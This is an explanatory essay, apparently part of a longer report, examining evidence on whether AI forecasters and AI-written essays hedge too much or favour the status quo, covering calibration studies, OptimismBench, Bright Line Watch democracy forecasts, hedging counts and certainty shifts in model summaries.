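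Evidence on other human forecasters is more limited. In Dai and colleagues' data, the crowd's average calibration gap was 5.5 points, about half of Claude Sonnet 4's. The comparison may favour the humans, because for Polymarket questions the human measure uses prices up to the market's close, when more news was available.

In Lu's results, the forecasters whom Metaculus paid to answer 157 of the same questions had a mean Brier score of 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's mean of 0.1352, although o3 answered a larger set of questions. Lu concludes that the experts were far ahead, but Lu compares the experts' median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean.

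The median gives some indication of how bold the experts were. A median squared error of 0.0225 means that on half of the questions their forecasts were within 15 points of what happened. Their mean, 0.1573, is much higher because they made large errors on some of the rest. Bold forecasters normally have a low median and a much higher mean. For example, someone who gives 85% to events that happen 85% of the time has a median score of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.1275. The experts' mean is somewhat higher than that, which could reflect harder questions or a little overconfidence. Telling which would require their own calibration curve.

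## Do the forecasts lean towards familiar outcomes?

Status quo bias needs a different test from numerical hedging. Suppose a model gives a government a 3% chance of falling within the year when the evidence supports 10%. The forecast is too confident rather than hedged, so extremising would make it worse. A coefficient of √3 would lower the 3% to about 0.2%.

Expecting the familiar outcome is usually right. If governments of this kind fall in 3% of years and the forecaster knows nothing that sets this one apart, 3% is the correct forecast, even if the government then falls. The forecaster shows status quo bias when there is evidence that should raise the forecast, such as a lost budget vote, but they barely raise it.

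### Using base rates well

Makers of the more successful forecasting bots seem to pay more attention to base rates. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus' own analyses, includes a survey of bot makers from the autumn 2025 tournament. Of the 15 highest-placed winners, 40% (six people) said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% (perhaps one person) in the lower half of the winners. The top 15 also spent nearly three times as much on each question, so their use of base rates may not explain their higher placing.

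*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates part of this skill. It gives a model the same problem with stated base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, and checks how far the answer moves. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the evidence is nine times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't, the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%.

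In log-odds the multiplication becomes addition, so the correct answers, plotted against the base rates, lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. A model that doesn't use base rates gives the same answer each time, so its slope is 0. A model that uses the base rate correctly but gives the evidence too little weight also has a slope of 1, but its line is too low. Only the second error resembles status quo bias, and it can't be detected from the slope alone.

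Reasonable forecasters can choose different base rates for the same question. In *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, collected forecasts from three AI systems on whether the US Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a prominent opponent of the president. The systems' rationales differed on whether to count such cases since Watergate or only those in 2025–2026. A forecaster who uses the longer period will usually predict less change if the recent years were unusual, but isn't necessarily biased.

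### Judging only the events that happened

People often complain that forecasts are timid after an event such as a coup or a breakthrough, when they look back and find that forecasters had given it a very low probability.

But if a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 100 events, about ten will happen. A critic who reviews only those ten will find a squared error of 0.81 on each. Over all 100 events the Brier score is 0.09, the best possible for anyone who gives them all the same probability. If the forecaster accepted the criticism and said 30% next time, the squared error on each of the ten would fall to 0.49, but the overall score would worsen to 0.13.

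An audit of a model's worst forecasts, such as one done on Claude Opus 4.6, can help explain individual failures, but it can't show how often the model underrates change.

Sometimes the resolved questions are a skewed sample because of when they resolve. In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a set of 39 Metaculus questions about possible damage to democratic norms, each asked for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028. A question can resolve as Yes as soon as the event occurs, but it can resolve as No only when the period ends, unless the event becomes impossible earlier. So anyone who checked calibration on the resolved questions in August 2026 would have found that nearly all of them had resolved as Yes.

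Seven questions resolved as Yes after the launch. Five had the highest probabilities on the list, and the other two had been at 7% and 13%. Those two are not good examples of status quo bias, because the qualifying events had already happened. The first question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January, soon enough after leaving active duty to meet the criteria, and the Metaculus crowd was still at 7% when the question resolved. The second was whether a government agency would award a large benefit to a firm after spending linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had already given such a contract to the prison company GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a pro-Trump fund.

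The crowd had missed facts, which is a different mistake from underrating the chance of change. Two of the AI systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, had found qualifying evidence and gave both questions probabilities between 92% and 100%. The third, Mantic, gave 24% and 31%. Searching for events that might already count could also mislead the systems. Preseen gave a 98% chance that some state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and FutureSearch gave 61%, while Metaculus was at 3%. Bright Line Watch did not consider their evidence strong enough to resolve the question.

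Falling probabilities can also make forecasters look increasingly timid when the only change is that less time remains. If an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year and the risk is constant, the chance falls to about 16% (1 − √0.7) after six months without it. The Metaculus forecasts for 2025–2026 drifted downwards during 2026, but Bright Line Watch adjusted for the time left and found that most had stayed fairly stable since January.

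### Counting change and continuity separately

A valid test is to take every event to which a model gave a probability of about 10%, whether or not it happened, and count how many occurred. The counts must be separate for questions about change and questions about continuity, because the bias can cancel out when the two are combined.

An ordinary calibration chart can hide a lean towards familiar outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 200 events a 10% chance. Half are changes, such as a minister resigning, and 16 of those 100 happen. The other half are continuations, such as a minister surviving a scandal, and only four of those happen. The model underrates change in both halves. It gives change a 10% chance in the first half, where change happens 16% of the time, and a 90% chance in the second, where it happens 96% of the time. But 20 of the 200 events happen, exactly 10%, so the chart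 would show perfect calibration.

The shift in Platt scaling would also miss this bias if an analyst fitted it to the questions as worded, because Yes means change in some questions and continuity in others. The analyst would first have to recode the questions so that Yes always meant change.

The test needs many questions. Among 100 independent events that each have a 10% chance, anywhere from about four to 16 could easily happen by luck. Rare upheavals are harder to test, since distinguishing a true rate of 6% from a stated 3% takes several hundred events. Underestimating rare events, like mild hedging, would barely affect a forecaster's place on a leaderboard. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that happen 5% of the time loses an average of only 0.0016 Brier points per event.

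Someone also has to decide what counts as change. If house prices have risen every year for a decade, another rise changes the price but continues the trend, while a forecaster who predicts flat prices expects the trend to stop.

Little ran half of this test on human specialists in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*. Bright Line Watch had surveyed political scientists several times on the probability of events that would be bad for American democracy, 69 of which had a clear outcome. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but only 22% happened. When an individual expert put an event above 90%, it happened 61% of the time.

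Most of these events were departures from normal politics, so the experts' error was the opposite of status quo bias. The surveys included only nine neutral events, too few to show whether the experts overestimate the chance of bad events in particular or of dramatic events in general. Either way, if a model gave lower probabilities than these experts, its forecasts might look complacent by comparison but still be more accurate.

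### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a directional lean without waiting for outcomes. They tested 16 models from eight companies on 60 short invented scenarios about exams, businesses, habits, public policy and similar matters. One of their examples, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, works like this:

1. The model reads about a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar.
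2. It estimates the chance that the student passes the exam, and answers 72%.
3. In a separate query, it estimates the chance that the student does not pass, and answers 20%.
4. The answers should add up to 100 but add up to 92, so this pair scores −8.

The formula, which Cho and Koshiyama call Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They ran each question five to ten times and averaged the scores over the scenarios, leaving out answers of exactly 50%. They call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models scored as optimistic, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small Chinese model. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite the −8 in the example. Only two of Anthropic's models scored as pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%,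 the models repeated it and the departure from 100 disappeared.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 chat models with their base models, which predict text but have not had the further training, called post-training, that turns them into assistants. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. It also raised the score of Google's Gemma-2-2b by more than 53 points, though that is a single pair.

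This is better evidence about training than a comparison of finished products, because the two models in each pair share the same design and initial training. It counts against the simple theory that post-training makes all models cautious, but it doesn't show which part of post-training matters. Post-training also didn't always bring the answers closer to consistency, as the smallest Qwen model went from −12.4 to −21.4.

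The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are doubtful, however, because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats the two answers alike. A model that puts a student's chance of passing at 72% and of failing at 20% scores −8. Swapping the two figures gives the same score, although the forecast is then far more pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama give average answers for six models, and these show how much this matters. The last column below reconciles each pair by averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure):

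| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Reconciled chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Haiku counts as optimistic, yet it rated failure as more likely than success. Sonnet counts as pessimistic, but its reconciled chance of success is about the same as Haiku's. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge part of the problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both answers. The score mainly measures whether a model overrates or underrates whichever outcome the question names. This still matters for forecasting because tournament questions often name a change ("Will the minister resign?").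 A model with a positive score may therefore give change too much probability, and one with a negative score too little. Asking the question both ways and averaging the answers removes the inconsistency.

The scenarios also can't show whether the answers are accurate. The student doesn't exist and never took the exam, so 72% is neither right nor wrong. A model that gave a government a 3% chance of falling and a 97% chance of surviving would get a perfect score of zero, however strong the evidence of a crisis. Success also doesn't always mean change. A shop's new online channel becoming profitable is a change, but a person keeping up an exercise routine is continuity. Cho and Koshiyama did not give the scenarios to people, so the results can't show whether models are more inconsistent than human experts.

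### Forecasts of AI progress

The best-known examples of forecasts that were too low concern AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and the 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026 is one of many examples. Yet 5% was well above the historical frequency. In the 25 years after the prizes began in 2000, mathematicians solved one of the seven problems and AI solved none, so the forecasters must have allowed for some acceleration. If they were wrong, they misjudged how fast AI was improving, and past solutions are a poor guide to that.

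A single 5% event can't establish a bias. Alexander also points to the writer Ben Todd's long list of other failed AI forecasts, but a list of failures risks the error described above unless it comes with the forecasts that proved right or too high. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem.

The near-term results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are stronger evidence, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. A general bias towards the status quo should have made them underestimate both. Their underestimate of AI progress therefore seems specific to that field. It also isn't peculiar to language models, since these forecasters were all human.

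Forecasts of larger upheavals usually can't be scored. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Both are confident forecasts against change. Alexander, whose own movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unlike the ones the systems have been shown to forecast well. He may be right, but treaties of this kind are rare, and a competent forecaster without special evidence would also give a low number.

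### Political scientists and AI systems on American democracy

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists six of the questions from its Threat Index, with the same wording and fine print that the Metaculus forecasters saw. It then compared the experts' corrected median with the Metaculus crowd and the three AI systems:

| Event | Range of forecasts | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
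| Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent, 2027–2028 | 46–61% | Metaculus 53% |
| Espionage Act charges against a journalist, 2027–2028 | 13–30% | |
| President suspends habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court), 2027–2028 | 4–11% | |
| Officials block or remove a nominee for statewide office from the ballot, 2025–2026 | 2–5% | |
| Two or more losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor races refuse to concede, 2026 | 14–42% | Experts 14%, Metaculus 17%, Preseen 26%, FutureSearch 37%, Mantic 42% |
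| President or another official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2027–2028 | 11–45% | Mantic 11%, Preseen 15%, FutureSearch 17%, experts 24%, Metaculus 45% |

The AI systems were bolder than both human groups about candidates refusing to concede, and more cautious than both about court orders. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the two least likely events. Across these six questions, the AI systems did not consistently lean towards the familiar outcome.

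That reading depends on the correction, which is meant to undo the pessimism that Little found in earlier surveys. Little fitted a flexible curve relating the experts' median forecast to how often such events had happened. The curve turns a median of 70% into 41%, and a median of 50% into 14%. It is steep because the experts' medians separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% occurred, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did. The correction improved the medians' Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. Little appears to have fitted and scored the curve on the same 69 events, so the gain on new questions is likely to be smaller.

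Bright Line Watch used the same kind of curve in July. If it was close to the earlier one, the experts' corrected forecast of 14% on refusals to concede came from a raw median near 50%, and their corrected 24% on court orders came from a raw median between 50% and 70%. Compared with those raw numbers, all three AI systems would seem to lean towards the status quo on both questions. The corrected numbers are the better comparison because the raw ones have a poor record. But the lower part of the curve rests on a single event that happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter, so the corrected 14% could easily be several points off.

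The forecasts also come from different dates. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates Mantic's to 16 June and the Metaculus snapshot to 11 August, with the others in between. Some of the disagreement may reflect news from those eight weeks.

The November elections haven't clearly settled the question about conceding. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quotes a Wired report from the day after the vote that candidates who had predicted fraud seemed to be accepting defeat. A week later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted The New York Times suggesting that refusals to concede might be "more frequent than ever", with several House races and Alaska's Senate race still undecided. Neither counts refusals in competitive Senate and governor races, which is the count needed to answer the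 question. Even a clear No would be only weak evidence against the AI systems' median of 37%.

The full index gives a broader comparison, though only with the Metaculus crowd. Bright Line Watch collected AI forecasts on 38 questions for 2027–2028. The median of the three AI systems differed from Metaculus by 20 percentage points or more on eight questions, and was lower on five and higher on three. The largest gap was over whether the president's net worth would reach four times its level before taking office, which Metaculus put at 66% and the AI systems at 14% to 31%. When Metaculus gave an event a 15% chance or less, the AI median was within six points in all but one case, so if the models underrate the rarer upheavals on this list, the human crowd probably does too.

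For several of these questions, it isn't obvious which outcome is the familiar one. Metaculus gave at least a 75% chance of recurring to eight events that had already happened in 2025–2026, such as mass pardons of the president's allies. The AI median was lower on four, higher on three and equal on one. The biggest difference was on murders or attempted murders of judges and legislators. Metaculus gave a 79% chance of two or more victims in 2027–2028, while Preseen gave 27% and FutureSearch 87%. Preseen's number could seem sensible to a forecaster who considered the longer history, but could seem like status quo bias to one who looked only at the previous two years.

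The systems also differed considerably from one another. Over all the 2027–2028 questions, FutureSearch's average probability was 42%, Mantic's 34% and Preseen's 31%. Preseen's own forecasts on court orders are hard to reconcile with each other. It gave a 67% chance that an official would order law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2025–2026, largely because past events might already qualify, but only a 15% chance for the following two years. If this had probably happened once already, 15% looks low for it happening again.

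## Hedging words in generated essays

Complaints about hedged AI writing are mostly about the prose, which can be more or less cautious than the forecast it accompanies. A model may write three paragraphs full of "may" and "could" and then give an event a 90% chance, or write a confident essay and then give the event a 60% chance.

Linguists distinguish hedges from boosters, often using a scheme that Ken Hyland published in 2005. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) describes hedges, such as "perhaps", "could" and "in my view", as words that show a writer is reluctant to be categorical, either because the claim may be false or because readers may object to it. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "must", strengthen the writer's commitment to a claim and leave readers less room to disagree.

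By this definition, a polite writer can hedge a claim without doubting it. Readers also use "hedging" for several habits that have different effects. A writer who says that the harvest "will probably fail" reports uncertainty and gives readers some idea of the odds. Writing "some analysts expect the harvest to fail" attributes the view to other people and leaves the writer's own view open. A disclaimer that nobody can predict the future applies equally to every forecast, so it adds nothing to this one. A writer can also present both sides and give no verdict, without using any qualifying words.

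### Why counts mislead

The simplest measure is the number of hedges per 1,000 words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, uses a fixed list of 57 words, from "apparently" to "usually", and counts every match. Here is how that list would treat three versions of an invented forecast, on a question where the evidence supports 70%:

| Version | Text | Hedges on the list | Probability conveyed |
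|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The coalition will probably fall before June, because its junior partner seems ready to vote against the budget. The chance is around 70%. | 3 | 70% |
| Balanced | Some analysts expect the coalition to fall before June, while others point out that it has survived three budgets. Much will depend on the junior partner. | 0 | None |
| Assertive | The coalition will fall before June. Its junior partner has turned against the budget, and nothing can save the government. | 0 | Near 100% |

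The qualified version has a very high rate of hedging, at 130 hedges per 1,000 words, but it's the only one that gives the reader the right odds. Counting hedges can't distinguish the other two, although the assertive version is far too confident and the balanced version makes no forecast that anyone could score. A reader who took the assertive version to mean 100% would have an expected Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the qualified one.

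The conference study acknowledges that its counts ignore how a word is used, so a hedge in a quoted passage counts as much as one of the writer's own. Jiang and Hyland reduced this problem by reading every match and discarding, for example, "may" where it gives permission. Both coded a 10% sample and agreed on 96% of it. But checking matches doesn't help with the balanced version, because it contains no hedging words to match.

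Some researchers use classifiers, programs trained to rate how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that existing classifiers weren't sensitive enough, because the classifiers gave nearly everything a high score and barely separated moderately certain sentences from very certain ones. The team instead had a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare two texts at a time and choose the more certain one.

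They also asked 129 people to make such comparisons, covering 240 pairs of texts. Agreement between people was weak, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's choices correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one reader, but readers often disagree about which of two texts is more hedged.

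AI judges are riskier when they rate quality. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models reviewed versions of scientific papers worded with different levels of confidence. All three gave lower scores when hedges were added to a confident version. A test that relies on such judges could therefore penalise an essay for stating its uncertainty.

### How experts use "likely"

Human experts aren't always clear about probability either. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain".

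Tetlock later made a similar complaint about pundits. If a commentator says that a war "could" break out, no outcome can prove them wrong, which is why forecasting tournaments ask for numbers. An AI essay may look evasive next to a superforecaster's estimate of 85%, but a newspaper column by a human specialist would be just as hard to score.

Readers also interpret these words differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The same review describes experiments in which people took an expression to mean a higher probability when the event was common. Readers may therefore take "likely" to mean a higher probability in a forecast of rain than in a forecast of a coup.

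*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found that different populations broadly agree on what most of them mean, with "possible" as the notable exception. An analyst who writes "likely" can therefore predict roughly how readers will interpret it on average, but not how a particular reader will.

### Essays by models, students and experts

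In the best-known counts, AI essays contain fewer hedges than student essays. Jiang and Hyland compared 145 essays by GPT-4 with 145 by British students, on topics such as fox hunting, boxing and Britain's relationship with the EU. The students used 21.3 hedges per 1,000 words and GPT-4 used 7.5. GPT-4 also used fewer boosters (3.1 compared with 9.9), so more of its statements had neither a qualifier nor added emphasis.

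More than half of the difference in hedges comes from the word "would", which the students used as a hedge 599 times and GPT-4 used 18 times. But "would" is hard to avoid in an essay about a ban that hasn't happened ("boxers would lose their jobs"), and it doesn't necessarily express much doubt. Without it, the rates are 13.6 for the students and 7.2 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 still hedged about half as often. The prompt may account for some of the remaining difference, since it asked GPT-4 for a persuasive style.

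These students are not experts, and Jiang and Hyland point out that they used far more stance markers (hedges, boosters, and expressions of attitude or self-reference) than writers of published research articles do, perhaps from inexperience. GPT-4 used fewer than those writers, so the result might also hold against experts, although that comparison covers all stance markers together. *Rhetorical distinctions*, an earlier paper by Jiang and Hyland (2025), also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British students.

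Genre also affects how common hedges are. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* reports that hedges and boosters were common in both sets of articles, as the conventions of academic writing require.

The most relevant comparison is *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), which uses newer models and experienced writers. It covers 150 human essays published before ChatGPT's release: 75 by experts, from outlets such as Aeon, The New Yorker and The Guardian, and 75 by non-academic writers on Medium and in Real Life magazine. Another 75 essays, on the experts' topics, were generated by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

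Bakhshi separates "genuine" markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of probability, from "performed" ones, which only sound uncertain. The table gives the average number of each per 100 sentences, and the share of essays that ended without resolving their question:

| Writers | Genuine | Performed | Total | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 3% |
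| Non-experts | 18.2 | 5.8 | 24.0 | 8% |
| Models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 35.6 | 24% |

The experts and the models used nearly the same number of hedging markers, so a count alone would not have distinguished them. But about a third of the models' markers were performed, compared with a sixth of the experts'. This fits the common impression that AI essays hedge without saying what they are unsure about.

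The essays' endings fit the usual complaint even better. Eighteen of the 75 model essays left the question open, compared with two of the experts', even though the prompt told the models to take a clear position. Still, most of the model essays reached some kind of conclusion. Bakhshi classed 76% of them as ending in a synthesis, which is not significantly different from the experts' 67%.

The prompt weakens the comparison because it told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", instructions the human writers did not have. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have caused it, along with some of the open endings. A language model applied the labels without a formal check against human coders, and distinguishing genuine from performed uncertainty is a matter of judgement. Bakhshi found no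 significant differences between the four models, but with 12 to 31 essays from each, the study could have detected only large ones.

Other studies find differences between models. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, then compared the result with what the human had written next. Their main collection has 8,290 texts, including academic articles, news and television scripts. GPT-4o and its smaller version used more downtoners (words such as "barely" and "nearly") than the human writers, while all four versions of Meta's Llama 3 used fewer. Some of the largest differences in style had little to do with hedging. For example, GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("..., evading the blows") at 5.3 times the human rate.

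Models also differ in how they change hedging when they revise essays. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) used essays by second-language writers, which averaged 8.0 hedges per 1,000 words. One model cut this to 4.0, GPT-4o barely changed it (7.9), and DeepSeek v3.2 raised it to 8.7. The writers weren't experts, and their hedging varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.6, so a single AI essay could have twice the human average and still be well within the human range.

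Changes in published writing are also mixed. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, hedging declined in the abstracts of preprints in AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical ones. The abstracts include both assisted and unassisted writing, so they are only indirect evidence of how models write.

Attribution is less well studied. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a model cited expert opinion and statistics more often in their essays than people who wrote without one. This can improve an essay that names the experts and explains their evidence, but it is evasive when unnamed "experts" replace the writer's own judgement. A writer can also use "critics argue" to report a dispute without taking a side. In Jiang and Hyland's data, "argue" was one of the few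 hedges that GPT-4 used about as often as the students did (50 times, compared with 44), so it made up 9% of GPT-4's hedges and under 3% of theirs.

### Qualifications lost in summaries

Summaries allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check the wording against an original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader than its authors did:

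- It drops a limit on who or what the claim covers, as when a result about the patients in a trial becomes a claim about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was associated" becomes "is associated".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Experts had also written summaries of 100 medical articles for physicians, in NEJM Journal Watch. These summaries were not significantly more likely to contain broad claims than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the experts. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that broad claims were nearly five times as common.

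Many readers wouldn't notice some of these changes, such as a switch from "was" to "is", but others could affect treatment. One article concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

The broad claims often still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore keep its hedging words but omit important qualifications, namely which patients the researchers studied, at what dose and for how long. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. However, summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad claims.

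Belem and colleagues tested newer models and measured certainty directly. They had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. In one case, a radiologist wrote that a lung disease might explain what an X-ray showed, but in Qwen3-8B's paraphrase the disease was the cause.

Across the five models in the main test, 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. These figures include differences that the judge model rated only slight, and human readers agreed poorly on such judgements.

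The larger models give a more mixed picture. When they rewrote scientific findings as news, the changes were as follows (the last column is the total share of changed sentences minus the share that became more certain):

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, although it mostly strengthened them when it paraphrased radiology reports. A reader who used only GPT-5.4 for science news could reasonably find it too cautious, while a reader of Gemini's versions would find them not cautious enough.

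Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to journalists' news stories about these findings, and 24% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 40% to 75% for the models. The journalists had different aims and more context, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the models weren't simply imitating the average science story.

When the instructions explicitly said to preserve certainty, increases and decreases roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain the text was. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain in one paraphrase, and 40% after paraphrasing its own output five times. If someone has a model summarise a report and then shorten the summary, each step may remove more of the original doubt.

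Both groups of researchers suggest that training on human preferences could be responsible, because raters may reward answers that sound decisive. Bridgewater's researchers blamed the same training for overly cautious probabilities. Training could produce both decisive prose and cautious probabilities if raters like firm wording but mark down extreme numbers, though none of these studies tested that.

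### Matching the wording to the odds

Prose is too hedged when its claims are true more often than its wording implies. Linguistic calibration is the match between the confidence the wording conveys and the chance that the claim is true. If readers take "probably" to mean 75% on average, then about three quarters of a writer's "probably" claims should turn out to be true. The writer would be hedging too much if 95% of them were true, and too little if only half were.

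Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, applied this idea to models' answers to factual, medical and mathematical questions. They compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions, using an average of 336 ratings for each. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 then answered questions using such expressions, and the researchers tested whether people's numbers predicted which answers were right. The numbers did better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems.

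One reason is that the models often use words such as "possible" with much less doubt than people do. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense would then read an answer that is probably right as hedged. To correct for this, Duan and colleagues estimate a value for each word from how often the model is right when it uses that word. This helps a computer interpret the answers, but human readers would still see the misleading word.

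Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, change the wording itself. Suppose a model writes, "The treaty was signed in 1848." Their method works roughly like this:

1. Three other models estimate how confident a reader would think the sentence is, for example 95%.
2. Platt scaling, fitted to earlier answers whose correctness is known, converts that figure into a realistic one. If answers that sounded this confident were right 70% of the time, the new target is about 70%.
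3. The system searches a list of hedging expressions for the five that best match the target, in both their average meaning and how much readers would disagree about it.
4. An editing model uses them to rewrite the sentence, perhaps as "The treaty was probably signed in 1848."

The method worked best with a different starting estimate, which the system made by having the model answer the question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. This version cut the calibration error of the wording by between 45% and 59% on three sets of questions, averaged over five open models. Simply telling the models to express their uncertainty did much worse at putting hedges in the right places.

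Yeh and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, using models in place of human readers and checking those models against human ratings. They did not test it on forecasts, where it would need a record of resolved questions to learn from. The method also can't supply missing knowledge. If a model is right 70% of the time but its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a perfectly calibrated rewrite would put "probably" in every sentence.

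## Generic content and sameness in generated essays

Cutting the needless hedges from an essay doesn't add any content to it. A bland essay makes few specific claims and takes many sentences to convey little information. It lists considerations without ranking them, and almost nothing in it would be false of a different case. Here are two invented answers to the question of whether a government will cut its fuel subsidy this year:

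> The fuel subsidy is one of the government's greatest challenges. It strains public finances, and powerful interests defend it. Only decisive leadership and clear communication will deliver lasting reform.

> The government will probably keep the subsidy until the March election, and perhaps until the summer. Truck drivers seem to matter more than the deficit. They blocked the capital for nine days after the last cut, while the country's main lender has apparently agreed to wait until June.

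The first answer has no hedges, but it is bland and doesn't answer the question. The second gives dates, ranks the drivers above the deficit, and could turn out to be wrong in several ways, even though it has four hedges in three sentences.

A single text can be bland, but homogeneity is similarity across many texts. If ten people ask a model about the subsidy and all receive the second answer, each has a specific essay, but the ten essays are homogeneous. Ten bland essays could also differ, if each listed different vague considerations. Someone with only one essay can judge whether it's bland but can't tell whether everyone else received the same one. Homogeneity matters to an editor who wants a range of views, and to anyone who consults several models for independent opinions, since models that give similar answers may also make the same errors.

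### Two tests for a single essay

One test for blandness is to replace the subject with a comparable one, such as a neighbouring country, a rival company or the same dispute ten years earlier, and count the sentences that still hold. If "pension system" replaces "fuel subsidy" in the first answer above, all three sentences are still plausible. In the second answer, the claims about the truck drivers and the lender no longer make sense.

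The substitute subject has to be close to the original, because even a bland paragraph about an election will stop making sense if the new subject is a chess tournament. Some sentences should survive the swap. An explanation of how subsidies affect a budget applies to many countries, and the reader may need it. A conclusion that survives is a worse sign, because the writer could have reached it without knowing anything about this case. Trying the same swap on an expert's essay shows roughly how many general sentences are normal.

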